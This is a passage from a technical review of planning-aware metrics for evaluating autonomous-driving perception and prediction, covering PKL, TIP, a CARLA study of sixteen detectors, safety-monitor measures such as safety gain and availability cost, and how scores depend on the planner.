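In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compared two predictions with the same average error of 0.075. One had the oncoming vehicle veering into the car's path, and the other had it steering away. The gradients were 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the path the vehicle actually took. In this test, the weight was 1 plus any excess over 0.57, so the weights were 1.33 and 1. The weighted error is therefore 33% higher for the dangerous prediction. (The papers say 25%, which is how much lower the harmless one is.)

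Ivanovic and Pavone also claim that their metrics better estimate closed-loop performance, meaning how well the car drives when its actions affect what happens next. Their experiments don't measure this. They do show that minimizing the cost function closely reproduces human driving, with the largest deviation in each scene averaging 0.6 to 0.7 meters in each direction, and that the weights pick out sensible cases, such as a jaywalking pedestrian. Li and Yang add that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, whereas missing a car entirely is a large change.

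### Errors that change the planner's choice

Li and Yang, who worked at the self-driving company QCraft, raised a different objection to PKL, that the size of a change in the car's path can be a poor measure of how harmful the change is. If the software detects a traffic cone that isn't there, the car may take a long but harmless detour. Another error may shift the path only slightly but make the car hit a real cone.

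Li and Yang assumed a planner that gives every action a utility in every possible situation and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The planner's preference for the correct action over an alternative is the difference between their expected utilities. Li and Yang represented the perception error as one vector and the difference between the two actions' utilities as another. The error changes the preference by the vectors' inner product.

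Any error therefore has a planning-critical part, which is parallel to the utility difference and changes the preference between the two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which is perpendicular to that difference and does not affect the choice between them.

In their example, a car two meters wide drives along the middle of a road six meters wide, with a cone somewhere ahead. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the cone is within a meter of the center line and no penalty otherwise, while braking hard always carries a penalty of 5. The cone is actually two to three meters to one side, so driving on is better by 5. If the detector places it within a meter of the center line, braking looks better by 5 and the car stops unnecessarily. If the detector instead places it two to three meters to the other side, driving on still looks better by 5. The second error is larger, at five meters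 rather than two, but only the first changes what the car does.

Li and Yang's score, TIP, measures the largest drop in the planner's preference for the correct action over any alternative. They showed ten human drivers 258 pairs of scenarios that the metrics ranked differently by severity. The drivers agreed with TIP 82% of the time when it was compared with the nuScenes score, but only 61% when it was compared with PKL.

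A developer could also use TIP to decide when to stop training. The nuScenes score of QCraft's own detector tended to rise throughout 15 epochs, while TIP and PKL barely improved after the seventh. Li and Yang suggest that stopping early might even improve driving, but they did not compare the detector stopped early with the one trained longer on the road.

### Sixteen detectors in a driving simulator

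Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that none of the earlier metrics came with evidence that it tracked driving performance better than mAP did. To test the metrics, they trained eight types of detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and connected all 16 versions to the same planner. Each version then drove 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the absolute correlation between each metric and two outcomes. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

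| Metric | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' endpoints | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary detection scores did better than both planner-based scores. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

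This is the best evidence in driving research that standalone accuracy can be a good guide, but it comes from only 16 detectors. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.784 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, so the differences in the first column may be noise. Including half-trained detectors probably raised all the correlations by widening the range of quality. Schreier and colleagues also computed the detection scores on-policy, from the drives themselves, and scores from a fixed dataset might predict driving less well.

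The experiment also didn't test PKL, TIP or planning-informed weights. It measured the distance between plans, which treats a harmless detour and a dangerous one the same if they are equally long. The result does show that running a planner isn't enough to make a metric better. Computing the offline scores took about four minutes, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

### Monitors that stop the car

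A car can also have a monitor that checks the detector and triggers a safe response, such as an emergency stop, when it flags a likely error. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures of how such a monitor affects the whole system.

- Safety gain is the average safety of the system with the monitor minus its average safety without it.
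- Residual hazard is the average safety that perfect perception would give minus the average safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the average progress on the system's task without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. Unlike net benefit, the three measures keep safety and lost service separate, so calculating them doesn't require deciding how much lost service a gain in safety is worth.

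Ordinary detection scores are a special case of safety gain and availability cost. If every undetected error is equally dangerous and every false alarm equally disruptive, then safety gain is the true-positive rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are wrong, and availability cost is the false-positive rate multiplied by the share that are right.

In this invented example, some errors are more dangerous than others. A detector makes an error on 100 of 1,000 trips. Ten of these errors would cause a collision, and the other 90 concern objects that don't affect the car. Any alarm from a monitor stops the car and ends the trip. Monitor A catches 88 of the harmless errors and two of the dangerous ones, while monitor B catches 21 harmless errors and nine dangerous ones.

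| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| False alarms on trips without errors | 9 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Collisions prevented | 2 | 9 |
| Collisions remaining | 8 | 1 |
| Safety gain | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Residual hazard | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Availability cost | 0.097 | 0.066 |

Without a monitor, the car completes 990 trips. Monitor A stops 99 trips, two of which would have ended in a collision, so it loses 97 successful trips. Monitor B stops 75 trips and loses 66 successful ones. Monitor A has better true-positive and false-positive rates, but the car is less safe and completes fewer trips with it than with Monitor B.

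Guerin and colleagues found a similar reversal in the CARLA simulator. In 53 simulations, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Most of these simulations included image faults such as smoke or sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
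|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of detection errors and raised false alarms on 9% of correct frames. But in simulated driving it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percentage points. The simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time because the car never restarted after an alarm. The safety result is also uncertain because it rests on about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented four.

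In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It caught 80% of the unsafe sites but removed only about a third of the hazard in the final choice of landing site. Sometimes it rejected the only safe site, so the drone had to come down by parachute wherever it was.

### What a single planner can hide

A task-aware metric measures a detector and the system around it together. In the extreme case, a planner that ignored all other vehicles would give every detector a perfect PKL of zero. In a more realistic example from Philion and colleagues, phantom pedestrians on the pavement made no difference to a car waiting at a light, but an autonomous taxi looking for its passenger would need to detect people there accurately.

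Even a planner's braking limit can change which error is worst. Li and Yang simulated a car traveling at 14 meters per second that failed to detect a stationary obstacle. For a planner that brakes gently and needs about 30 meters to stop, TIP rated a miss at 30 meters as the worst. At 20 or 25 meters, the car would have hit the obstacle even with correct detection. A planner that brakes harder can stop in about 20 meters, so it could have avoided those collisions. Li and Yang therefore advise comparing scores only when they come from the same planner, and testing that planner thoroughly first. Reward models have the same limitation, since one that trains a particular policy well may train another badly.

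Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Check Your Blind Spots*. Their system uses the planner during driving to decide which parts of a camera image to examine in detail. It inserts a hypothetical object at each location and checks whether the planner would then slow down or brake harder. It examines the locations where it would, along with the detected objects responsible for the current action. On three datasets, the system used about a quarter of the pixels and, on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, chose the same action as a system that examined the whole image in detail.

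The researchers switched to a planner that follows a curved path. When they kept the image regions chosen for a straight path, the actions differed on 5.4% of frames in one dataset, compared with 2.5% when they used regions chosen for the new planner. Keeping the old regions led to a similar increase in the other two datasets.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) used only the laws of motion to calculate how hard a car would have to brake for an object it missed, and how much speed it would lose by reacting to one that wasn't there. On the nuScenes dataset, one detection system produced 10% fewer phantom cars than another but would have caused about 50% more unnecessary slowing, because its phantoms lasted longer. But without a planner, the calculation doesn't account for lanes, and roughly 90% of the missed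 cars it rated as critical were not in the self-driving car's path.

### How far practice has followed

By 2025, these metrics had not become standard. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) called planning-aware metrics "underutilized" and found that most benchmarks still tested prediction in isolation. Others, such as nuPlan and CARLA, scored the whole drive, often without examining the prediction module. The researchers recommended a benchmark between these extremes that would test a prediction module with various detectors and planners, so that results would also depend less on any one planner. Published benchmarks don't show what companies do internally, though, and at least one company, QCraft, had applied TIP to its own detector.

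The review also warns that scores computed from recordings are often poor proxies for closed-loop driving performance. In a recording, other drivers can't react to the car, and one mistake can't lead to the next. Kaul and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their metrics for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying safety.

Pham Cong and colleagues (November 2026) added a closed-loop test, driving 155 simulated routes three times each. Their system braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per drive, compared with 3.97 for the detector that examined the whole image. Their main target had been agreement with that detector, so a system with a perfect score would have copied the detector's extra braking.
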